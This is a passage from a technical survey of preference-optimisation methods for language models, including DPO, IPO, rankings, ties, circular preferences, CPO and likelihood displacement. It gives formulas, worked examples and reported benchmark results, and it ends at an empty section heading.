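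They also learned to recognise ties. On new Chinese-English pairs, DPO trained without ties correctly classified 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of ties. It gave most ties a preference probability near 0 or 1, so a model trained only on clear wins can badly overstate how strongly one answer is preferred. The Rao-Kupper version correctly classified 75% of clear pairs and 72% of ties. However, these ties are pairs that a metric scored closely, and annotators who declare a tie may mean something else, such as that both answers are unacceptable.

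### Rankings of more than two answers

When annotators rank several answers, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model is the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on. For K answers with scores s₁ to s_K, listed from best to worst:

P(ranking) = product over k = 1, …, K of exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_{k+1}) + … + exp(s_K))

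If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best is chosen first with probability 67% and the second-best is chosen next with probability 73%, so the full ranking has probability 49%. Replacing the scores with DPO's implicit rewards gives a training loss, and Z(x) still cancels because it is the same for every answer to the prompt.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, argue that this treats a ranking too simply and propose a loss based on a search-engine metric that gives the top places the most weight. They also found an easier way to improve ordinary DPO, which is to compare the best answer with a range of worse ones instead of only the worst. The worst answer is often so bad that the model learns little from the comparison. Adding every other possible pair brought no significant further gain.

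A full ranking creates a new problem, because it forces an order on answers that are equally good. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, avoid this with GraphDPO. They sort the answers to a prompt into layers of equal quality and compare each answer only with those in lower layers:

loss for answer i = −s_i + log(exp(s_i) + sum of exp(s_k) over all answers k in lower layers)

The total loss averages this over all answers that have at least one answer below them. If three of eight answers are correct, each correct answer is compared with the five wrong ones but not with the other correct ones. With two answers in different layers, the formula reduces to DPO.

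Liu and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the current policy. The scores below are percentages on two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. PRO and LiPO are earlier methods that learn from full rankings.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (best against worst) | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
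| LiPO | 89.7 | 85.4 | 69.0 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |

Mathematical answers were either right or wrong, so the graphs for GSM8K and MATH-500 had only two layers. With no finer ranking to learn, the gain came from comparing each right answer with all the wrong ones and from not ranking tied answers against each other. Only the programming graphs could have more layers, because they ranked programs by the share of tests passed. But the starting model's answers formed three or more layers for fewer than a fifth of programming prompts.

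Human preferences would be a harder test, because people often find two answers incomparable. GraphDPO places such answers in the same layer, as if they were tied. Suppose an annotator prefers a precise technical answer to a vague technical one but cannot compare either with the plain answer for patients. Any layer that includes the plain answer gives it a rank that the annotator never gave it. The loss also works for graphs without layers, which could represent this case, but Liu and colleagues did not test such graphs. Comparisons among three answers could also be used to distinguish groups of annotators with different tastes.

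### Getting the strengths

ODPO needs a score or grade for every pair, and there is more than one way to convert grades to numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces its grades equally by default, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the step from "better" to "much better", which annotators may not have intended. Whitfill avoids grades by asking how much a better response is worth in money, a unit that means the same on every prompt. Adding 25,000 of these judgments to preference training gave better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, than methods that used only the order of the answers.

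Ratings from AI models are more common. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways to use them. Rating DPO (RDPO) adds the rating to the reward that the policy should maximise. The resulting loss has the same form as ODPO's, with the offset proportional to the rating gap. ML-RDPO keeps the DPO loss and adds a penalty for the squared difference between the implicit reward gap and the rating gap. Because the two terms are separate, ML-RDPO also works when only some pairs have ratings.

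Their theoretical result explains why ratings should help. For methods that learn only from which answer won, the best known guarantees require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the range of the reward. Accurate ratings remove this exponential dependence. The result fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the weaker answer almost never wins when the lead is large.

In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, RDPO came first in three of six comparisons and second or third in the others. Viano and colleagues then swapped the ratings of the two answers in up to 30% of the pairs. RDPO's performance dropped quickly when it was set to rely heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed when it was set to rely on them less. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings. None of these methods uses the individual ratings, so they don't distinguish a pair of excellent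 answers from a pair of terrible ones with the same rating gap.

People use rating scales inconsistently, even when they agree about which answer is better. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) therefore ask which of two preferences is stronger, instead of asking for a numerical rating of each. During training, the model's current implicit reward gap on the pair with the weaker preference becomes the offset for the pair with the stronger one. The two pairs can have different prompts. Each implicit reward contains an unknown term that depends on the prompt, which prevents comparing individual rewards across prompts, but this term cancels when the gap is calculated, so the gaps can be compared.

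A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way, with 5,000 preferences and comparisons by GPT-4.1, beat a DPO model in 62% of cases, according to a reward model. A model trained with rating gaps as offsets won in 57%. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, the new method scored 11.1% and rating gaps scored 10.4%, a difference within the margin of error. Both did better than DPO, which scored 7.7%.

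How the researchers chose the pairs mattered as much as the labels. One sampling scheme raised accuracy in predicting held-out preferences from 71% to 80%, but it did not fall when they replaced the comparisons with random ones. So the gain probably came from seeing many weak preferences and had little to do with information about preference strength.

### Strength that varies between people

The same preference can also be strong for one person and weak for another. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) represents this by replacing DPO's fixed β with a probability distribution over β and learning that distribution along with the policy. If h is the difference between the two log-ratios, the predicted chance of the recorded choice is the average of σ(β · h) over that distribution.

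Suppose h is 4, and half the population has a β of 0.5 while the other half has a β of 0.02. The first half chooses the better-scoring answer 88% of the time and the second 52%, so the average is 70%. Since β is always positive, everyone is more likely to choose the better-scoring answer. MixDPO can therefore represent people whose preferences differ in strength, but not a clinician and a patient who want opposite things. It also learns one distribution for the whole dataset, so it does not show which annotators or pairs had strong preferences.

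Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for the distribution, log-normal and gamma. On PRISM, a dataset with more than 1,500 annotators of diverse backgrounds, a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate against its SFT version rose from 51% with DPO to 60% with log-normal and 62% with gamma. On Anthropic's dialogue dataset, log-normal raised the win rate by about 2 points, but gamma lowered it from 69% to 58%. The learned spread of β was also smallest on that dataset, which comes from a narrower group of annotators. The spread may indicate how much preference strength varies, but the method's results depend heavily on the shape chosen for the distribution, and nobody can check that choice because the data has no strength labels.

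### Whether close pairs are worth keeping

If we know how strongly one answer is preferred in each pair, the simplest way to use this information is to drop the weak pairs. About half of the pairs in UltraFeedback have a rating gap below 1, so this could remove much of a dataset. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split the dataset by rating gap and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each part. Training on pairs with smaller gaps produced worse models.

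They then tried a different loss for the close pairs. Their method, also called MixDPO but unrelated to distributions over β, first applies DPO to the pairs with larger gaps, then uses the preferred answers from the 7,387 closest pairs for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised the length-corrected win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, and the fine-tuning did better than stopping after the DPO stage. But on Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method was also sensitive to the cut-off. When the researchers moved all pairs with a gap below 1.5 to fine-tuning, the AlpacaEval result dropped to 3.8%, well below DPO's.

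Fine-tuning ignores the rejected answer, so the close pairs helped as examples of good writing. These results therefore do not show that a model can learn much from a slight preference. Chen and colleagues instead treat close pairs as ties, which keeps the comparison and teaches the model that the difference is small. Both approaches seem better than training on a close pair as though one answer were clearly preferred.

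### Degree without reasons

Offsets, ties and rankings capture two parts of a layered preference, how strong it is and how it orders several answers, but not the reasons for it. For example, an annotator might reject one blood-test answer because it misreads the ferritin level and, in another pair, reject an answer because it is condescending. If the annotator gives both pairs the same strong grade, ODPO assigns them the same offset.

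A large offset also does not establish a priority. An annotator who puts accuracy first might give accuracy errors a gap of 4 and style faults a gap of 1. In a single score, five style improvements could then outweigh one medical error. Larger gaps for accuracy make this less likely, but they amount to a strict priority only if the possible gains in style have a known limit. Scoring each criterion separately would at least keep accuracy and style apart.

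Accounting for preference strength can do more harm when the data doesn't record the situation the annotator had in mind. An annotator who pictures a worried patient may strongly prefer the plain answer, and the resulting offset pushes the model harder towards that answer, even when a haematologist is asking.

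## From preference probabilities to scores: certain and circular preferences (IPO)

ODPO changes how large a score gap the loss demands, but it still assumes that people's choices come from scores. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) starts from preference probabilities instead. The probability p(y ≻ y′) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′, which is well defined whether or not anyone has scores in mind. DPO handles these probabilities badly when they are close to 0 or 1. The paper's alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), avoids this problem and remains well defined when preferences are circular.

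### One objective for DPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues define a family of objectives called ΨPO (Ψ is the Greek letter psi). For each prompt, the goal is to find the policy π that maximises

(average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over answers y from π and y′ from μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here μ is the distribution that the dataset's answers came from, and τ plays the role of β. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much an increase in the probability of winning is worth at each starting probability.

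DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). Under the Bradley-Terry model, p(y ≻ y′) is σ(r(y) − r(y′)). Taking the log-odds undoes the logistic function σ, leaving r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over y′ gives r(y) minus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect which policy is best. Maximising the average log-odds is therefore the same as maximising the reward, the goal DPO shares with RLHF.

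Log-odds magnify differences between probabilities near 0% and 100%. Raising an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the objective, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The second increase counts more than five times as much, even though it changes the outcome of fewer than one comparison in 100, compared with one in 10 for the first.

### When one answer always wins

If everyone prefers y to y′, the score gap between them under the Bradley-Terry model is infinite. Dividing that gap by β leaves it infinite, so the rejected answer has a probability of zero however high β is.

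Few real preferences are this certain, but small samples often make them look certain. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three randomly chosen annotators will all choose it about half the time. *Explicit Preference Optimization* points out that, with one label per pair, the policy that minimises DPO's loss does not depend on the reference model.

According to Azar and colleagues, this problem is less severe in RLHF because developers regularise the reward model. This keeps its scores from approaching infinity, so the final policy stays closer to the reference model. DPO drops the reward model and so loses this safeguard.

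DPO models rarely collapse completely in practice. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) attribute this to constraints that the derivation leaves out, such as early stopping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters). But with such constraints, DPO and RLHF are no longer guaranteed to have the same optimum. When Hu and colleagues added the same weight-decay penalty to both in a simulation, the two policies moved further apart as the penalty grew. How far a DPO model moves from its reference therefore depends on the length of training and the learning rate as well as on β, which may partly explain why DPO works best at low learning rates.

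### IPO's limited target

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so the policy simply maximises its chance of beating an answer from the dataset. The reward for an answer becomes its average win rate:

w(y) = average of p(y ≻ y′) over answers y′ from μ

The best policy has the same form as before, with w in place of the reward. It is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/τ). Comparing two answers cancels the normalising constant and gives the difference between their log-ratios:

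h(y, y′) = log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) − log(π*(y′) / π_ref(y′)) = (w(y) − w(y′)) / τ

Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so this difference can never exceed 1/τ.

Training could fit h to its target by least squares, except that nobody knows the win rates. Azar and colleagues prove that the label of a single comparison can stand in for the difference in win rates, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. This does not change which policy minimises the average loss, as long as both answers in each pair are independent draws from μ. Each preference pair then counts twice. In the order (y_w, y_l) the target for h is 1/τ, and in the order (y_l, y_w) it is 0. The best compromise is halfway between them, which gives the loss

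L_IPO = average over preference pairs of ( h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

Unlike DPO's loss, this one starts rising once the gap on a pair passes 1/(2τ).

Suppose there are only two answers, the dataset draws each equally often, and β = τ = 0.1. If 80% of people prefer the first answer, its average win rate is 65%, because half of its opponents are copies of itself, which it beats 50% of the time. The second answer's win rate is 35%, so IPO's target for the gap is (0.65 − 0.35)/0.1 = 3. Minimising the loss gives the same gap, since 80% of the labels set a target of 5 and 20% set a target of −5, which average to 3. DPO's target is log(0.8/0.2)/0.1 = 13.9.

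The last two columns of the table assume that the reference model gives each answer a probability of 50%.

| People who prefer the first answer | DPO's target gap | IPO's target gap | First answer's probability, DPO | First answer's probability, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 88% | 62% |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 99.9999% | 95% |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 | almost 100% | 99.3% |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 | 100% | 99.3% |

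Part of the difference is a matter of scale. For preference rates near 50%, DPO's target grows four times as fast as IPO's at the same setting. Lowering τ to 0.025 removes this difference. IPO's target then rises to 12 at a rate of 80%, close to DPO's 13.9, and to 20 at a rate of 100%, where DPO's target is infinite.

### Tests with three and four answers

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on bandit problems, which have a few fixed options and no prompt. The policy was a set of probabilities for three answers, a, b and c, and started from a uniform reference.

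In the first test, the dataset contained one comparison for each pair: a beat b and c, and b beat c. DPO moved all the probability to a, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was high. Under IPO's formula, the probabilities of a, b and c are 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1.

The second test included an answer, c, that never won a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced c's probability to zero at every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually. Most answers in a language model's preference dataset appear only once, so under DPO a single lost comparison could rule out a good answer. However, the dataset printed for this test contains only a and b, with one win each. Neither method would change c's probability with that data, so the actual data must have included at least one comparison that c lost.

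The third test used four answers with known preference probabilities. Each cell gives the chance that the answer in that row beats the answer in that column:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄, which beats every other answer, while DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to y₁'s 99% win rate against y₂, but y₄ has both a higher average win rate and higher average log-odds than y₁. With many evenly sampled pairs, DPO ranks answers by average win rate (Borda count), as IPO does, so minimising its loss should put y₄ first. DPO's ranking of y₁ first must have come from something else, perhaps the sampling or the training.

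None of these tests involved a language model. They show clearly that DPO's penalty can fail, but they provide little evidence of how often this harms a real model. Later benchmark comparisons address that question more directly.

### Circular preferences

The first three answers in that table form a cycle, in which y₁ usually beats y₂, y₂ usually beats y₃, and y₃ usually beats y₁. No scores can reproduce this, because the first two preferences require y₁ to score higher than y₃, and the third requires it to score lower.

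IPO's objective does not require such scores to exist, since every answer has an average win rate even when preferences are circular, but averaging removes the cycle. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. If the dataset contains the three answers equally often, their average win rates are 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B. IPO therefore ranks A first, C second and B third, although most people prefer C to A and B to C.

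The order also depends on how often each answer appears in the dataset. If 80% of the answers are C and the rest are split evenly between A and B, the win rates become 54% for B, 50% for C and 46% for A. IPO now ranks B first and A last, although nobody's preferences have changed. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling and the reference model, so researchers can study the effect of each separately.

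An answer that beats every other answer in direct comparison does not always come first either. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time, but B beats C 99% of the time, then B has the highest average win rate. IPO's choice of y₄ in the third test was therefore specific to that example.

### Where cycles come from

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a clinician, a patient and a carer rank three answers to the blood-test question, A, B and C, from best to worst. The clinician ranks them A, B, C, the patient B, C, A, and the carer C, A, B. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Recording who is asking would remove this cycle, because each person's ranking fits a set of scores.

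One person can also produce a cycle by attending to different features in different pairs. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) presents a modified Bradley-Terry model of this. Each item has a value for every feature, and each feature has a weight. The model assumes that people compare two items only on the few features where the items differ most. The probability of choosing one item over the other is the logistic function of their weighted difference on those features.

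The next table gives three invented answers with equal weights for all features:

| Answer | Technical detail | Plain wording | Next steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Someone who considers every feature ranks A first and C last. If the same person notices only the largest difference in each pair, their choices form a cycle. They prefer A to B for its technical detail, B to C for its wording, and C to A for its next steps. Collecting a separate verdict on each feature would remove this cycle, but knowing who made the choices would not.

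*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds cycles in this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings of each answer on several criteria, by letting a different criterion decide each pair. The results show that real answers can have the right mix of strengths for a cycle, but not that people switch criteria.

### How common cycles are

Bower and Balzano analysed 5,150 judgments of which of two US legislative districts was more compact. In 48 groups of three districts, every pair had been compared, and a majority favoured the first district over the second and the second over the third. None of these groups formed a cycle, in which a majority would also favour the third over the first. The Bradley-Terry model implies a stricter condition, under which the first district should beat the third at least as often as it beats the second, and at least as often as the second beats the third.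 Seventeen of the groups violated this condition, though sampling noise could explain some of the violations.

Some evidence also suggested that people judge pairs differently from longer lists. For 4 of 20 pairs, the district that people usually chose in the direct comparison usually ranked below the other when people ordered more districts at once. The salient-feature model predicted people's rankings better than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model on six of seven test sets, but the two did about equally well on a dataset of shoe comparisons.

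Crispino, Arjas and colleagues (2017) report a much higher figure in *A Bayesian Mallows approach to non-transitive pair comparison data*. They recorded the motion of a cellist's bow stroke and turned it into 12 abstract sounds. Each of 46 listeners heard 30 pairs and had to choose the sound in each pair that more strongly evoked human movement. The choices of 37 listeners, about 80%, contained at least one contradiction. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, where they describe the data as sound preferences and the contradictions as circular choices.

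So the listeners were judging a perceptual quality, not which sound they liked better. The 80% also includes every listener who contradicted themselves at least once. With 30 random pairs of the 66 possible, a listener would compare all three pairs in about 20 groups of three sounds. If only 8% of these groups were circular, around 80% of listeners would still have at least one cycle. Crispino and colleagues treated the contradictions as mistakes in reporting an underlying ranking. Listeners could not declare a tie.

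Li and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that allows two sounds to have no order. It predicted the choices better than models that assume complete rankings. It scored 1,594 on a measure where lower is better, while the best of the other models scored 2,047. In several groups of listeners, many sounds shared the top layer and only a few were clearly worse. Many of the contradictions may therefore have come from forcing people to choose between sounds they could not rank.

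Evidence on text is more limited. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined selected data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. It found that GPT-4 beat every other model, although the preferences did not form a consistent ranking overall. These results compare models across many prompts, so they do not show how often preferences among answers to one prompt are circular.

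AI judges, which label many DPO datasets, also have circular preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested them on long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Random choices would make a quarter of all groups of three circular.

Together, these results give little reason to think that strong, stable cycles are common. Inconsistent choices are common, but many may come from noise or near-ties. Departures from the Bradley-Terry model that don't involve cycles may matter more in practice.

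### Keeping the whole preference relation

To represent a cycle, a model has to store preferences between pairs of answers instead of a score for each answer. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to estimate the chance that a person prefers one answer to another, then looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies each produce an answer and the preferred answer wins. If both sides use it, neither can win more often by changing alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, even when preferences are circular.

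In the cycle with rates of 90%, 60% and 60%, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives A and B a probability of one sixth each and C a probability of two thirds. Every answer wins half the time against this mixture. A has the highest average win rate in an even dataset, but a policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C. Unlike IPO's ranking, the equilibrium does not change with the mix of answers in the dataset.

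*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a game in which one policy moves first, points out that the equilibrium must be a mixture when no single answer beats all the others. Munos and colleagues regard mixing as an advantage when people disagree. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. A policy that only maximises a Bradley-Terry reward always gives the same answer, and a tiny change in group sizes can switch it to another, while the equilibrium mixture barely changes. But RLHF as developers use it includes a KL penalty, which would also soften the switch because the rewards are almost equal, so the example overstates the difference between the two methods. A mixture also chooses among answers at random, so a clinician may get the answer that patients prefer, and vice versa.

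*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) links IPO to this approach. Its method keeps IPO's squared loss but draws both answers from the current policy and has a preference model label them. Each answer therefore competes against the policy's own answers. If training moves the policy towards A, A appears more often as an opponent, so C, which beats A, wins more often and training shifts back towards C. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the process can settle only at the Nash equilibrium of the game with a KL penalty, and that its average update equals that of self-play. Online DPO generally settles elsewhere. With only two answers, the two methods settle at the same policy only if people are evenly split.

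### Criticisms of IPO

IPO trains the policy towards the same change from the reference model on every pair with a single label, even when the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's loss can therefore be zero while the policy still ranks the answers wrongly. With τ = 0.1, the target gap is 5, so a rejected answer that starts out e⁸ (about 3,000) times as likely as the preferred one is still e³ (about 20) times as likely when the loss reaches zero.

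The opposite problem arises when the reference model is already good. Suppose 80% of people prefer the plain answer and the reference model gives it 80% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO's target gap is still 3, which raises the plain answer's probability to almost 99%. *Explicit Preference Optimization* proves that if DPO, IPO or any of a wide class of related losses improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor, it must make the policy worse on prompts where the reference model already matches people's preferences. With a very weak penalty, IPO also puts all the probability on one answer, as DPO does. This is a fault if the developer wants the model's answers to reflect how opinion divides, but not if they want the most popular answer every time.

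As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes, IPO also shares DPO's weakness of not limiting how far each answer's probability can move. Its loss limits only how far the ratio between two answers' probabilities can move.

IPO adds little for modelling layered preferences. With one label per pair, the target is 1/(2τ) whether the rejected response contains a misspelling or a tenfold overdose, and the label doesn't record why it was rejected. Constrained versions, such as the one in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), treat cost separately from reward, so they also need a judgment of cost.

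The preference probability p(y ≻ y′) is an average over people and the situations they had in mind. If half of the annotators imagine a clinician and half imagine a patient, the technical answer to the blood-test question beats the plain one half the time. IPO's target gap for that pair is then zero, so the policy keeps the reference model's balance between the two styles.

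## Dropping the reference model: CPO and SimPO

IPO limits how far training can move the policy from the reference model. Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) remove the reference model from the loss and score an answer by the probability the policy gives it. This reduces the memory and compute needed for training, but removes the term that ties a DPO policy to its starting point. CPO adds a term that trains the policy to imitate preferred answers, while SimPO relies on a low learning rate and varied data to keep the policy from drifting.

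### What the reference model costs

DPO has to run both answers in each preference pair through two models. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, say this takes twice the memory and processing. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured a much smaller difference. SimPO cut run time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation.

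The doubling applies only to the forward pass, in which a model computes probabilities. The policy also needs a backward pass to update its parameters, which takes roughly twice as much computation as its forward pass, so the reference model accounts for about a quarter of the total. Developers can also run the reference model separately from training. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO would then need no more memory than SimPO, although running it separately is not standard practice.

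### When the score and the probability disagree

As with IPO, a model trained with DPO can score a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −40. Training moves these to −55 and −45. The log-ratios are now +5 and −5, so with β = 0.1 the implicit reward gap is 1.0 in favour of the preferred answer. But the rejected answer is still about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as the preferred one.

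*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* gives the exact condition for correcting such a pair. If the reference model's log-probability is higher for the rejected answer than for the preferred one by c, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss on it is at most −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.47 if c is 5, to 0.13 if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50. DPO's gradient weight shrinks as the loss falls, so these pairs get the weakest updates when the policy is close to ranking them correctly.

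The study measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. Four open models trained with DPO or RLHF scored 40% to 42% on one dataset, whereas perfect optimisation would have given 93% to 99% at a moderate β. Part of the shortfall arises because preferred answers are usually longer, and every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. When the log-probability was averaged over tokens, the four models scored 53% or 54%.

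The researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, and by the time it started to overfit, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially misranked. Meng and colleagues similarly found that, in almost half of the UltraFeedback training pairs that their DPO model's implicit reward ranked correctly, the rejected answer had a higher average log-probability than the chosen one.

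A model can rank given answers poorly and still write good ones. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the policy moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The two measures agreed better when the researchers gave the reference model more weight in the loss. Removing the reference model makes rankings easier to correct, but these results suggest that better rankings may then be a less reliable sign of good writing.

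### How CPO removes the reference

Xu and colleagues developed CPO for machine translation. (Controllable Preference Optimization, a method for setting priorities among criteria, has the same initials.) They replace the reference model with a uniform one that gives every answer the same probability. Its two terms in the DPO loss then cancel, leaving

L_prefer = −(average over preference pairs of log σ( β · log π_θ(y_w|x) − β · log π_θ(y_l|x) ))

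To justify the replacement, they prove that this loss is an upper bound on a DPO loss, up to a constant. The reference model in that DPO loss is an ideal policy, π_w, that always gives the preferred answer. For a single pair, write a = π_θ(y_w|x)^β, b = π_θ(y_l|x)^β and k = π_w(y_l|x)^β. Since π_w(y_w|x) = 1, the DPO loss is

−log( ak / (ak + b) ) = −log a − log k + log(ak + b)

The term −log k does not depend on the policy, so it can go into the constant. Because k is at most 1, log(ak + b) is at most log(a + b). This leaves −log a + log(a + b), which is the loss with the uniform reference.

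The assumption about π_w is very strong. If an ideal policy gives the preferred answer with probability 1, it gives every other answer with probability 0, so k is 0 and the constant is infinite. The inequality then holds only as a limit, in which the DPO loss becomes β · (log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_θ(y_w|x)). This is the unweighted objective that made Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation model repeat the word "when". The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect CPO to behave like ordinary DPO, whose reference is an SFT model, so the case for CPO has to rest on experiments.

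The second part of CPO keeps the policy close to the preferred answers. Xu and colleagues require the KL divergence from π_w to the policy to stay small. Under the same assumption about π_w, this reduces to the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer:

L_CPO = L_prefer − (average over preference pairs of log π_θ(y_w|x))

In the loss as written, this imitation term is stronger than the preference term. It pushes up the preferred answer's log-probability with a constant weight of 1, while the preference term's weight is at most β, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.1.

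### Why preferred answers become less likely

The imitation term matters because DPO's loss can fall while preferred answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as a rewording of the preferred one, but they call it catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

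Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with single-token answers. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
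|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | a variant of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

Displacement was catastrophic when the two answers had similar meanings. Razin and colleagues explain this by how a language model chooses tokens, which is by comparing its internal state with a vector for each token. DPO pushes the state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never", where their shared negative meaning largely cancels out. The push may therefore do little to raise the probability of "No" and more to raise that of another token whose vector happens to point the same way, even "Yes".

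The same problem had more serious results with longer answers. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They scored each preference pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were, and used the scores to find the pairs that contributed most to displacement. Removing those pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding an imitation term.

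*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test data and, like Razin and colleagues, names similarity between the two answers as an important cause. This is awkward for layered preferences because the most informative pairs for teaching one criterion often differ only in that criterion. Two explanations of a blood test that differ only in whether they misread the ferritin level would isolate accuracy well, but training on them is also likely to cause displacement.

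*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. When the DPO loss is differentiated with respect to each answer's probability, the ratio of the two gradients is the inverse of the ratio of the probabilities. If the rejected answer is 100 times less likely than the preferred one, its gradient is 100 times larger. Training then mostly suppresses rejected answers, and preferred answers that share words with them also become less likely. However, the two gradients are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log-probabilities, so the shared words may be the more important part of the explanation.

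In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, preferred answers first gained probability and then lost it to answers that were not in the dataset. The effect was mildest when the policy was already reasonably likely to give both answers in a pair before training. Mathematics tests with a 13-billion-parameter model were consistent with this. GPT-4 gave full marks to 32% of solutions before DPO, 37% after DPO on the model's own answers, and 27% after DPO on answers from elsewhere. With a 33-billion-parameter model, scores for the two kinds of data differed by less than one point.

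An imitation term counters displacement by making the loss depend on the preferred answer's absolute probability. Suppose the term has a weight of 1 when added to ordinary DPO. Widening the gap on a pair can reduce the DPO loss by at most its initial value of 0.69, but each drop of 1 in the preferred answer's log-probability adds 1 to the imitation loss. A large fall in the preferred answer's probability can therefore no longer reduce the total loss on that pair.

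### The translation experiment

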